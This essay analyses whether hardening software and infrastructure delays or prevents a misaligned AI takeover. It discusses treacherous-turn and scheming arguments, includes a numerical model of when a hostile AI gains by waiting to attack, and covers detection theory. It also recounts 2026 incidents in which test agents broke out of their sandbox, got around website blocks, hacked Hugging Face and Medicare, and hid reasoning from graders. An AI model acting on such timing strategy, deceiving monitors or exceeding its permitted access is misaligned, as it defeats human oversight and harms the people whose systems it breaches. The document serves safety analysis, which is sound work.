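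Anthropic concludes that companies may need to rethink defences that make an attack tedious but not impossible. A model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly, so these defences may become considerably weaker, though Anthropic expects hard barriers to remain important. Anthropic was describing its own product, and outsiders couldn't check most of the results at the time because over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and their details were secret. But AISI's tests of the same model also found a large improvement.

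In tests on Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could reach from another computer. After several thousand searches, it hadn't turned any of them into a working attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. But when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it combined two to four flaws into a working attack on the system's core in nearly a dozen cases. A stronger model might get past the defences from another computer as well.

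Carlini and colleagues use the term "hard barrier" more loosely than a cryptographer would. One of their examples is placing the core of the operating system at a random location in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find it. No mathematical limit protects that secret, and Mythos Preview sometimes found a second flaw that revealed the location. In effect, the practice increases the number of flaws an attacker needs.

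Such layers can work very well for a time and then fail quickly. Suppose an attack needs three separate flaws and an AI has a one in ten chance of finding each. It succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If a better AI has an even chance of finding each flaw, it succeeds once in eight. A fivefold improvement at each step makes the whole attack 125 times more likely to succeed.

Something like this may have happened with the web browser Firefox. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The two models came out about two months apart, and at a doubling time of four months, the length of task they could complete should have grown by only about 40 per cent. Success rates and task lengths are different measures, so the trend may still be correct.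 But a security team that had watched Opus 4.6 fail nearly every time would have had little reason to expect the attacks to start working two months later.

Searching for flaws also costs less than the protection they undo. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The model found a way to crash the system that people had overlooked for 27 years, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the one that counts. If better programming made such flaws ten times rarer, an attacker might have to spend $200,000, which a government could easily afford. But, as Buterin argues, the developers can run the same search first.

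Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and a machine stays vulnerable until somebody installs the repair. In a further test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 that developers had already repaired. The model picked out 40 that looked useful and built a working attack for more than half of them. Owners used to have weeks to install an update while attackers worked out how to exploit the flaw, but they may now have only hours. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, after the Zero Energy tests, the NCSC advised organisations to find and fix flaws within hours rather than days.

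## Whether a patient attacker can simply wait

Postponing an attack by 13 months helps people only if something useful happens in those months. An AI that loses almost nothing by waiting, like Consensus-1, can hold back until it is nearly certain to win. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile superintelligence might spend years or even decades gathering resources, knowledge and influence before attacking, since it might never die. If it really loses nothing by waiting, hardening delays the attack without changing the result.

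### The treacherous turn

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the story of King Lear to explain why a misaligned AI might hide its goals. In Shakespeare's play, Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. The two eldest flatter him, then turn against him once they have the land. A misaligned AI would have a similar reason to hide its goals, because people would retrain it or switch it off if it revealed them while they still could.

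*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, cooperates better as it becomes smarter, and attacks without warning once it is strong enough. In Bostrom's story, driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires at innocent people. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgment, and smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in an isolated environment, where it behaves perfectly, and they let it out. The safety record is accurate, but it comes from AIs that were too weak to gain anything by attacking.

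Bostrom adds that an AI could start out honest and decide to betray people only later. One whose goal is to please its project's sponsor might do so honestly for years, until it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please him more. If people could still stop it, it would keep the idea to itself. An AI might also let its makers shut it down if it expected them to give their next system a similar goal. It could deliberately break down in a way that misled the engineers into trusting the next design.

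However, only some misaligned AIs would have a reason to wait. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), to have this reason an AI must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because the AI finds a way to remove the threat. This expectation can be wrong, so an AI might pretend to be aligned even when no opportunity is coming.

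The attacker also has to care about what happens after the wait. Joe Carlsmith's earlier report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of an AI that wants gold coins within the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, and so is "not patient enough." The attacker must also want a lot. Plenty of people would like a billion dollars, but few try to found a billion-dollar company, because the attempt is costly and probably won't work. Similarly, an AI that wants at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, has little reason to plan a takeover. Carlsmith isn't convinced that AIs will by default care equally about all future times, but he notes that if AI progress is fast, even a fairly impatient AI might not have long to wait.

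There is little experimental evidence on this. The evaluation team of TrojAI, an American government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, tried to produce a treacherous turn by training simple agents through trial and error. The simulated environment included an observer, and the rewards favoured a turn. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), none of the agents learned one, although the team could easily create similar behaviour by corrupting the training data or giving the agents examples to imitate. The agents were far too simple to reason about their situation. Their failure fits the suggestion in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that an AI would be unlikely to stumble on the strategy by trial and error, and would have to infer that the threat of modification could end, or already consider that possible.

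### What could make it hurry

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can the AI afford to wait*, argues that a misaligned AI might find waiting quite dangerous, mainly because training could change its goal. An AI that already behaves well for strategic reasons gets the same rewards whatever its real goal is, so training puts no particular pressure on the goal to change or to stay the same, and it could drift by accident. The AI might accept a small change to become more capable, but after several such changes it might want something its original version would have hated. The post suggests that the AI would weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chances of success, and attack when the two balanced.

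Hardening power stations or hospitals makes an AI go through more training before it can take over, though it doesn't make training change the AI's goals any faster. The extra training helps only until the AI learns to protect its goals. If the AI learns this before it can take over, it can wait through any amount of training with its goals unchanged.

An AI that waits also risks being replaced by its makers. The post discusses a hypothetical annual "death rate" for AI projects, which end because a competitor does better or a board dismisses the chief executive. The post's guess is that this rate is lower than the risk from training. But an AI would find replacement harder to avoid, so it might not wait for the last few percentage points of certainty.

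Carlsmith describes three successive models, and only the third will be able to escape. The first may be able to keep its goals through its own training by behaving well, but that doesn't give the third the same goals. To pass them on, the first would have to influence how people train the second, and the second would have to do the same for the third, while people monitor both. The first might not need to do this if models trained by similar methods end up with similar goals anyway. It might instead leave a back door in some code for the third to use, hoping that the third will help it in return.

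An AI that designs its own successor can wait more easily. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warns that a scheming model could preserve its objectives in the next one, so that a single misaligned model could compromise a whole line of increasingly powerful systems. The prospect of replacement therefore puts much less pressure on an AI that does its company's research. Hardening the company's internal systems matters most here, because it can keep an old model away from a new one's code and training data. Hardening systems outside the company helps less directly. If a company replaced its models every six months, a 13-month delay would allow two more replacements but would not stop a misaligned model from passing on its objectives.

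People might also discover what the AI wants. Hardening makes this more likely if it forces the AI to prepare visibly, for example by buying equipment or probing a network for flaws. Hardening does little to expose an AI that does its job and waits for people to give it more access. To catch that AI, researchers would need a test of its motives, which hardening doesn't provide.

Rivals can also make it risky for an AI to wait. Carlsmith considers an AI at a second-tier company that foresees a general uprising in a few years. By then, AIs with many different goals may be competing for power, and this one might get only a small share or none. It might act sooner, or decide the scheme isn't worth the trouble. Hardening slows hostile rivals too, which relieves some of the pressure on the AI to act first. But it also gives a trustworthy rival time to catch up, which is the outcome Davidson and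 Buterin hope for.

An AI may hurry because it expects defences to improve. Suppose a government announces that it will rewrite the software of every power station within three years. A hostile AI that can already break in has a strong reason to do so before the work is finished. Once the work is finished, an attack is less likely to succeed, and the AI may then have a reason to wait. Defenders can reduce the risk of an early attack by closing the easiest routes first and announcing the work afterwards.

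### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these pressures combine with hardening. Suppose that an AI that attacks today would win with probability *p*₀, and that its remaining chance of failure halves every six months as it improves. After *t* months its chance of winning is

1 − (1 − *p*₀) × 2^(−*t*/6).

Suppose also that in each month the attacker waits, there is a risk *h* that people discover or replace it and it never gets to attack. It does better to wait as long as the monthly percentage growth in its chance of winning exceeds *h*.

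If *h* is 2 per cent and *p*₀ is 0.9, waiting another month would raise the AI's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.911. That relative gain of 1.2 per cent isn't worth a 2 per cent risk of losing everything, so the AI attacks at once and wins nine times in ten.

Now suppose that hardening cuts *p*₀ to 0.3. Waiting another month would raise an attack's chance of success to 0.376, an improvement of about a quarter, so the AI waits. It keeps waiting for about 13.5 months, until the chance of success reaches 0.85 and the monthly improvement no longer outweighs the risk of being stopped. There is a 24 per cent chance that people stop it before then, so its overall chance of winning is about 0.65.

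The results for three levels of risk are as follows.

| Monthly risk of discovery or replacement | Overall chance without hardening | How long the AI waits after hardening | Overall chance after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% | Indefinitely | Approaches 100% |
| 2% | 90% | 13.5 months | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 3.6 months | 38% |

If the AI runs no risk of discovery, hardening only delays the attack. An AI willing to attack once it has a 99 per cent chance of winning would do so after about 37 months instead of 20, with the same chance of winning. Better monitoring alone doesn't help in this example either, because without hardening the AI can attack before anyone can catch it. In this model, delay lowers the AI's chance of winning only if something can expose or displace the AI while it waits.

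The higher risk also changes how the AI fails. When the risk rises from 2 to 10 per cent a month, the chance that people stop the AI before it attacks rises from 24 to 30 per cent, and the chance that it attacks and loses rises from 11 to 32 per cent. Much of the benefit of closer monitoring therefore comes from forcing the AI to gamble on an early attack, which is itself dangerous.

Caring about the distant future doesn't always make an AI wait. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes that any attempt to seize control succeeds, at a fixed cost, and that the risk of shutdown never changes. In one example, the AI values a reward in the next period at 99 per cent of the same reward now, and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period. Staying under human control is worth about 50 periods of reward to it, while seizing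 control is worth 99 periods of reward minus the cost of the fight. The AI therefore attacks immediately if the fight costs less than about 49 periods of reward, and never attacks otherwise. A more short-sighted AI would have less reason to attack, because it would care less about a future shutdown.

The two models differ because Saklakov's AI can't improve its odds. An AI waits because it expects a better chance later, so hardening encourages waiting when it makes an attack difficult today but doesn't stop the AI from overcoming that difficulty.

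### If defenders improve or trust grows

The illustration assumes that people harden the world once and then stop. If they kept improving the defences, the AI's chance of failure would fall more slowly. If it halved every 24 months instead of every six, with *p*₀ still at 0.3 and the risk at 2 per cent a month, the AI would wait about 19 months, and its overall chance of success would be 41 per cent instead of 65 per cent. If defenders kept pace exactly, its chance of success would stay at 30 per cent. Waiting would then gain it nothing, so it would either attack at once or not attack at all. Continuing to improve the defences would therefore help much more than a single large effort, at least if people can sustain the work.

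Trust, by contrast, favors waiting, because people watch a trusted AI less closely and give it more to do. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, like Karnofsky, imagines that AIs will run much of the economy before anything bad happens.

If growing trust halved the 2 per cent monthly risk every six months, the AI in the illustration would always gain more than it lost by waiting. Its overall chance of success would approach 84 per cent, despite the hardening. Months without incident would be enough to lower the risk in this way, unless people had decided beforehand to keep monitoring the AI however well it behaved.

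The AI might also misjudge its chances. If it didn't know about the hardening, it would still believe it had a 90 per cent chance of winning and attack at once, but it would win only 30 per cent of the time. Secret defences therefore do better than public ones in the illustration, although Buterin's deterrence works only if the AI knows about them. An AI that overestimated the risk of discovery would also attack too soon. If it believed the risk was 10 per cent a month when it was really 2, it would attack after 3.6 months, with an overall chance of about 50 per cent instead of 65.

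Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how often an AI would mistime a takeover. One expected the first AIs capable of a takeover to vary, with some breaking out too early and others waiting too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational about timing, though weaker ones might act recklessly. The first commenter replied that an AI could understand the world well but reason badly about its own future goals, since its training might never have tested that. The post suggests that the first AI able to attempt a takeover might be below human level at many tasks and superhuman at others, which makes some bad timing more plausible. A full superintelligence would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

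A third commenter questioned whether attacking and waiting were the only options. The commenter argued that people rarely consider taking over the world, and that an AI weaker than everyone else combined would probably look for safer ways to get what it wants, even if that meant admitting that its goals differed from other people's. The post's writer found this sensible and agreed that takeover is much less interesting to an AI that is unlikely to succeed. This is a point in favour of hardening, since a lower chance of success makes the alternatives look better. But the commenter had in mind AIs around or slightly above human level, and the AI in the illustration can expect its chance of success to rise.

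### Misreading a quiet period

In the illustration, if the risk of discovery was 2 per cent a month and the AI went undiscovered, people would see no attack for a year after hardening. Officials might conclude that the defences were working, and perhaps move the money elsewhere. Over the same year, the AI's chance of winning would have risen from 30 per cent to about 82 per cent.

A year without an attack is evidence that an AI is safe only to the extent that a hostile AI would have been likely to attack in that time. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would have had a 50 per cent chance of attacking within the year, a year without an attack should lower their estimate to 11 per cent. If a hostile AI would have been patient, with only a 1 per cent chance of attacking, their estimate should barely fall, to 19.8 per cent.

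Developers might try to get better evidence by repeatedly making the AI believe that training is over and that it is free to act. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this may not be enough. Errors in ordinary software turn up largely by chance, so more testing finds more of them. A treacherous turn is an "error" that the AI can place where it will do the most damage. The paper also considers a program that people trust only as long as it prints ones. To be completely sure that a random program of a given length was trustworthy, they would have to watch it print a certain number of ones, and that number grows faster with program length than any computable function. Real developers don't need complete certainty, but they can't get close to it just by watching for longer.

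If good behaviour never counted in an AI's favour, no AI could earn trust, and nobody could show that the worry was mistaken. But patience is unlikely to appear all at once. If the tendency to scheme grows gradually across generations of models, some earlier models should scheme badly and get caught. Several generations in which no model was caught would then be real evidence that the models aren't scheming. That evidence would be weaker if developers had trained each model to stop misbehaving visibly, because the training might have removed only the schemes that people could see.

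In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If no similar attack follows, it may be hard to tell whether developers have solved the problem or later models have become better at hiding it.

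A quiet period could also hide preparations even if no single AI is patient. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation, says that agents in separate training runs and tests had coordinated for several weeks through improvised channels. It argues that such coordination could help a later takeover even if current models care mostly about the near future. For example, they might badly weaken a company's security or leave a lasting foothold inside it, which a more capable model could use. Retiring those agents would not undo what they had done.

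People can learn more about their defences by attacking them than by waiting for someone else to. AISI's Zero Energy network would have looked secure indefinitely if nobody had tried to break into it. But such tests depend on the testers making a real effort. A misaligned AI tester could fail on purpose and keep the flaws it had found for later.

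## Whether defenders notice and react in time

A hostile AI risks discovery while it waits, and risks it more once it attacks, because it then has to do things that people might recognise as hostile. Hardening can make those things take longer, but only defenders who notice and react in time gain from it. In *Time Based Security* (1999), Winn Schwartau, an American writer on computer security, put this condition as a formula:

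*P* > *D* + *R*.

Here *P* is the protection time, or how long the defences hold, and *D* and *R* are the detection and response times. If the defences hold for ten hours, and the defenders take eight hours to notice the attack and four to stop it, the attacker has two hours to do damage. Three more hours of protection would prevent that, and so would noticing the attack three hours sooner. If the network has no protection, *P* is zero and the attacker can do damage for the whole of *D* + *R*, so faster detection still limits the harm.

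### Where the sensor sits

Engineers who protect nuclear sites count only the delay that comes after the first alarm. Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote a standard textbook on physical protection. She points out that earlier delay doesn't help the guards, because they haven't set off yet.

Suppose a thief needs 60 minutes to cut through the wall of a storeroom and another five to take what is inside and leave. The guards arrive 20 minutes after an alarm. They will stop the thief if a sensor on the wall detects the cutting when it starts, but they will arrive too late if the only sensor is inside the room.

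| Position of the sensor | Alarm sounds after | Time the thief still needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the outer fence | 0 minutes | 65 minutes | Guards arrive 45 minutes early |
| Two-thirds of the way into the wall | 40 minutes | 25 minutes | Guards arrive 5 minutes early |
| Inside the room | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Guards arrive 15 minutes late |

If the owner doubles the thickness of the wall, so that cutting it takes two hours, the guards get an extra hour if the sensor is on the fence. If it is inside the room, the alarm still sounds five minutes before the thief finishes, and the guards still arrive 15 minutes late. An owner with the sensor inside the room would do better to buy a steel cabinet for the room. If the cabinet took 20 minutes to open, the thief would need 25 minutes after the alarm, and the guards would arrive in time.

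The last useful moment for an alarm in the original example is 45 minutes into the attack, when the thief still needs 20. Engineers call this the critical detection point. Only sensors that the thief meets before it can help to stop the theft. If those sensors work independently, and their chances of catching the thief are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

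Two independent sensors with 50 and 60 per cent chances of detecting a thief have an 80 per cent chance together. A third sensor that never fails doesn't improve the chance of detecting the thief in time if the thief reaches it after the critical point, though it does let the owner learn of the theft sooner.

Garcia also counts an alarm as a detection only after someone has checked it and decided it is real. A guard who hears an alarm and blames the wind won't respond. This distinction proved important in 2026.

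### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack grew out of a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere.

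OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared store of software packages until it crashed, responders found that someone had taken over the store with an administrator's powers. They shut it down, rebuilt it with tighter rules and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detection and response didn't yet understand what the message board meant.

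OpenAI's monitoring worked. The June alarm came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the July alarm came six days before. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI would have lost little by stopping a test run. However, agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the staff may have found it hard to tell an agent doing its job from one that had gone beyond it. The same problem would arise with any AI asked to look for weaknesses in people's defences.

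Hardening played a small part. The rebuilt store went online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the repair. OpenAI had restarted the tests in the meantime.

On 19 July, OpenAI detected its agents' activity reasonably quickly but responded more slowly than the agents attacked. The alarm that finally led OpenAI to them sounded at 12:03 UTC. It was triggered by their activity on OpenAI's own systems and was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys and taken control of the machine they were running on. One agent had solved its assigned exercise three minutes earlier, at 17:34.

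The two companies made the connection only by sharing what each had found. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords because of the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. It then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

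OpenAI has since set itself faster targets. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. Detection and response would then take about an hour, if the monitor detects the behaviour immediately. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

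This is a company's judgement of its own tool, made with hindsight. The monitoring also relies partly on reading the notes a model writes while it reasons. The models involved wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the programs that graded them, but a more capable AI might not. Verma and Tkeshelashvili's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview considered how to hide its actions from a grader but left that reasoning out of its notes.

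### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first took secret data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator control over several groups of machines. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after security staff had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's account.

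Noticing and stopping the attack therefore took about 46 hours from the first command, while the internal defences had held for at most 13 hours. To satisfy Schwartau's condition, Hugging Face would have needed defences that held three and a half times as long, or staff who noticed and reacted in little more than a quarter of the time. It has worked mainly on noticing and reacting faster, and its alerts now reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The attack did not damage customers' models or datasets, but the agents had already copied private files, including answers to the tests they were taking.

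The company at least discovered the attack itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts its security signals, and that several of them together revealed the intrusion. But noze notes that other parts of the security system had also produced signals during the attack, and nobody raised their priority or combined them in time.

Part of the difficulty was the amount of evidence. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 from the Saturday, or more than five a minute. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need over seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to the open model GLM-5.2 and advises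 others to have such a model ready before an attack.

Better hardening would probably have slowed the agents, though nobody can say by how much. The biggest jump in their access came from a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given far too much authority, possibly years earlier. Without that mistake, the agents would have had to find another way to the same machines. They had already found several ways in, so this might have taken only an afternoon, but it might also have taken them past Monday, when the staff cut them off.

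### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public two weeks after that. He said the agent didn't seem to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

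Government emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show how the delay arose. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of the morning, it failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then tried the Medicare site and got in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. Nobody knew about the breach for up to 55 of the 84 days, and OpenAI knew for at least the last 29 without telling the Australians.

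OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, began testing the claim on Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

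Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the email, though he also called it "not super-sophisticated". By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI search about 50 petabytes of old records for others.

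Faster monitoring made OpenAI much quicker to report hacks. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now watches models in real time while it trains and tests them. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system in the autumn, the company told the state within 48 hours, compared with about 84 days in the Medicare case.

The Medicare attack was probably over within an hour, so even an instant email would not have stopped it. The email would still have let Services Australia repair the flaw twelve weeks earlier, before a more dangerous intruder found it. Detection after the fact helps against an attacker who will have to come back, but not against an attack that succeeds once and can't be reversed.

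The website blocked the agent's first requests, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that the agent "found a way around those blocks". The site was old, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. Two other targets seem to have withstood the agent's attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes failed attempts in May on a digital library at the University of New Mexico and on Data USA, a site that displays American government statistics. After failing to break into the library, the agent flooded the university's server with requests, which is easy to notice.

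These cases suggest that ordinary security can stop an agent that needs only a few figures and can look for them elsewhere. The agent that couldn't get its data from one Australian agency went to another, as the model of the easiest route predicts.

More worryingly, only the company that owned the agent noticed the Medicare incident, and it did so by reading its own records. That wouldn't work with an AI that had copied itself to somebody else's computers, or one that kept the records itself. Almost a year before these incidents, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection relied on developers' own testing and monitoring, with few independent checks. They also found no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.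 Such a threshold could have helped the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June.

### How human intruders compare

Defenders were often too slow for human intruders as well. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the same network. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024, and 51 seconds for the fastest. Google's security company Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in its 2024 cases went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victims found the intruder themselves and 26 when an outsider told them.

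The two companies studied different intrusions, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. But a defender who takes days to notice an intrusion can't stop one that takes an hour, whether a person or a program carries it out. By these standards, Hugging Face did well to notice within about two days, and Medicare did very badly.

Mandiant's figures also leave out every intrusion that nobody found. If OpenAI hadn't sent its email, the Medicare break-in might have been one of them. The true delay across all intrusions must be longer than the published one, and the gap is presumably widest for the most careful intruders. The figures are therefore least informative about the kind of attacker a superintelligence would be.

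### Decoys

A decoy can be a fake machine, password or file. It can waste an intruder's time, and it gives a much clearer alarm than most other sensors because legitimate users have no reason to touch it.

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, so the staff get a thousand false alarms a day. If an intruder sets off ten real alarms, only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and the staff may well stop looking. Now suppose the alarms come from decoys, which produce one false alarm a day, perhaps because an employee mistyped an address. If the intruder touches the decoys ten times, ten of the eleven alarms are real.

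The best-known experiment with human attackers is the Tularosa study, by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues. More than 130 professional penetration testers attacked a simulated network. Some faced decoys and others didn't, and the researchers told some in each group that the network might contain deception. The team's 2021 analysis found that decoys hindered the testers, and hindered them most when they had been warned about possible deception. Presumably the warning made them doubt the real machines too. If so, defenders should announce that they use decoys but keep the locations secret.

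Current AI agents seem to fall for decoys too, as Liu and colleagues found in their tests. After the Hugging Face attack, SANS, an American organisation that trains security staff, recommended using decoys liberally, arguing that agents can't easily tell real passwords and systems from fake ones. It expects decoys to slow an AI attacker and give defenders alarms they can trust. This is professional advice about present agents rather than a measurement.

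An intruder's chance of touching a decoy depends heavily on its skill and what it already knows. Suppose a network has 100 real machines and 25 decoys, and an intruder has to look at ten machines to find what it wants. If it picks them at random, it has a 90 per cent chance of touching at least one decoy. If it can recognise four out of five decoys and avoid them, the chance falls to 40 per cent. If it can't recognise any decoys but knows enough about the network to need only two machines, the chance is 36 per cent, and if it is an AI that helped to install the decoys, the chance is zero.

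### Loud attacks and quiet ones

Supporters of delay, including Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, expect an attack that takes more steps to be easier to discover, since each step might set off an alarm. Hugging Face's experience partly supports them, because the agents set off alarms in several systems long before anybody acted. But extra steps also give defenders more to read. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's investigators as saying that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the one that worked. Forcing an attacker to try more things helps only defenders who can sort the results as fast as the attacker produces them, which in practice means defenders with capable AI of their own.

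The July agents were also easier to catch than a superintelligence would be. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to hide from human reviewers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously finding out what it could do. An AI that put secrecy first would make fewer attempts, and hardening that closes an easily detected route might push it towards one that is harder to detect.

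The number of steps in an attack matters less than whether the attacker can choose them. An attacker that has to try many routes will probably set off an alarm on one of them, but one that has studied the system for a long time, or already works inside it, can pick a route without alarms. Extra steps should considerably raise the chance of discovering an AI that is only somewhat better than people, but they may hardly raise it for a superintelligence that people already trust.

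Even so, some steps in an attack are hard to hide. Buterin's genetic sensors would pick up a new germ in airport air whether or not anybody suspected an attack. A factory likewise needs electricity and deliveries of steel. Such sensors measure what an attack physically requires, so an attacker can't avoid them by behaving normally. But the attacker can still offer an innocent explanation for the factory, and if it manages the sensors, it can change what they report. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anybody detects the danger. In Garcia's terms, the critical detection point may come while the AI is still earning money and buying equipment, when most of what it does looks like ordinary business.

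Defenders also have to respond before the attack is finished. OpenAI's one-hour response target would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which took the agents most of a day, but far too slow for an attack that takes a few minutes once it begins. OpenAI is building a system that would end a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer. Automatic shutdown is an easy choice for a test run, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. Few people would want a program to shut down a power grid or ground an air force on the same evidence, and an attacker that could set off false alarms might use such a program as a weapon.

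Garcia's rule suggests putting delays as late in the attack as possible. If a laboratory must hold every order of dangerous material for a day before shipping it, anyone who noticed an earlier step has at least a day to act. A day's delay at the start of the attack, while the attacker gets past the laboratory's passwords, would help only if an alarm had already sounded. Late delays are also easier to enforce, because defenders need to guard a few final steps instead of every possible starting point. But defenders have to know which steps are final, and if nobody has noticed anything by the time the order ships, the delay has only set the attacker back a day.

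## What the time would be used for

Defenders could use a delay to repair software, prepare ways of cutting off a rogue AI, agree on switching it off, or hold back AI development while researchers learn how to make it safe. Repairing one flaw can take two weeks, while the slowest plan takes ten years. If the doubling time is four months, making an attack ten times harder gains about 13 months, which would be more than enough for some of this work but far too little for the rest.

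### Repairing software

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that developers could repair important software before attackers had models as good as Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partner organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. Much of the internet depends on this software, and volunteers often maintain it.

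Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source work. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. As far as it knew, they had repaired 629, about one in eight of those reported and one in sixty of the possible flaws found.

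Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the totals were 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs around the start of September. Over roughly two months, the models had found another 11,800 possible flaws while maintainers had repaired 208. At that pace, the maintainers would need about three and a half years to repair the flaws they already knew about, even if nobody reported any more.

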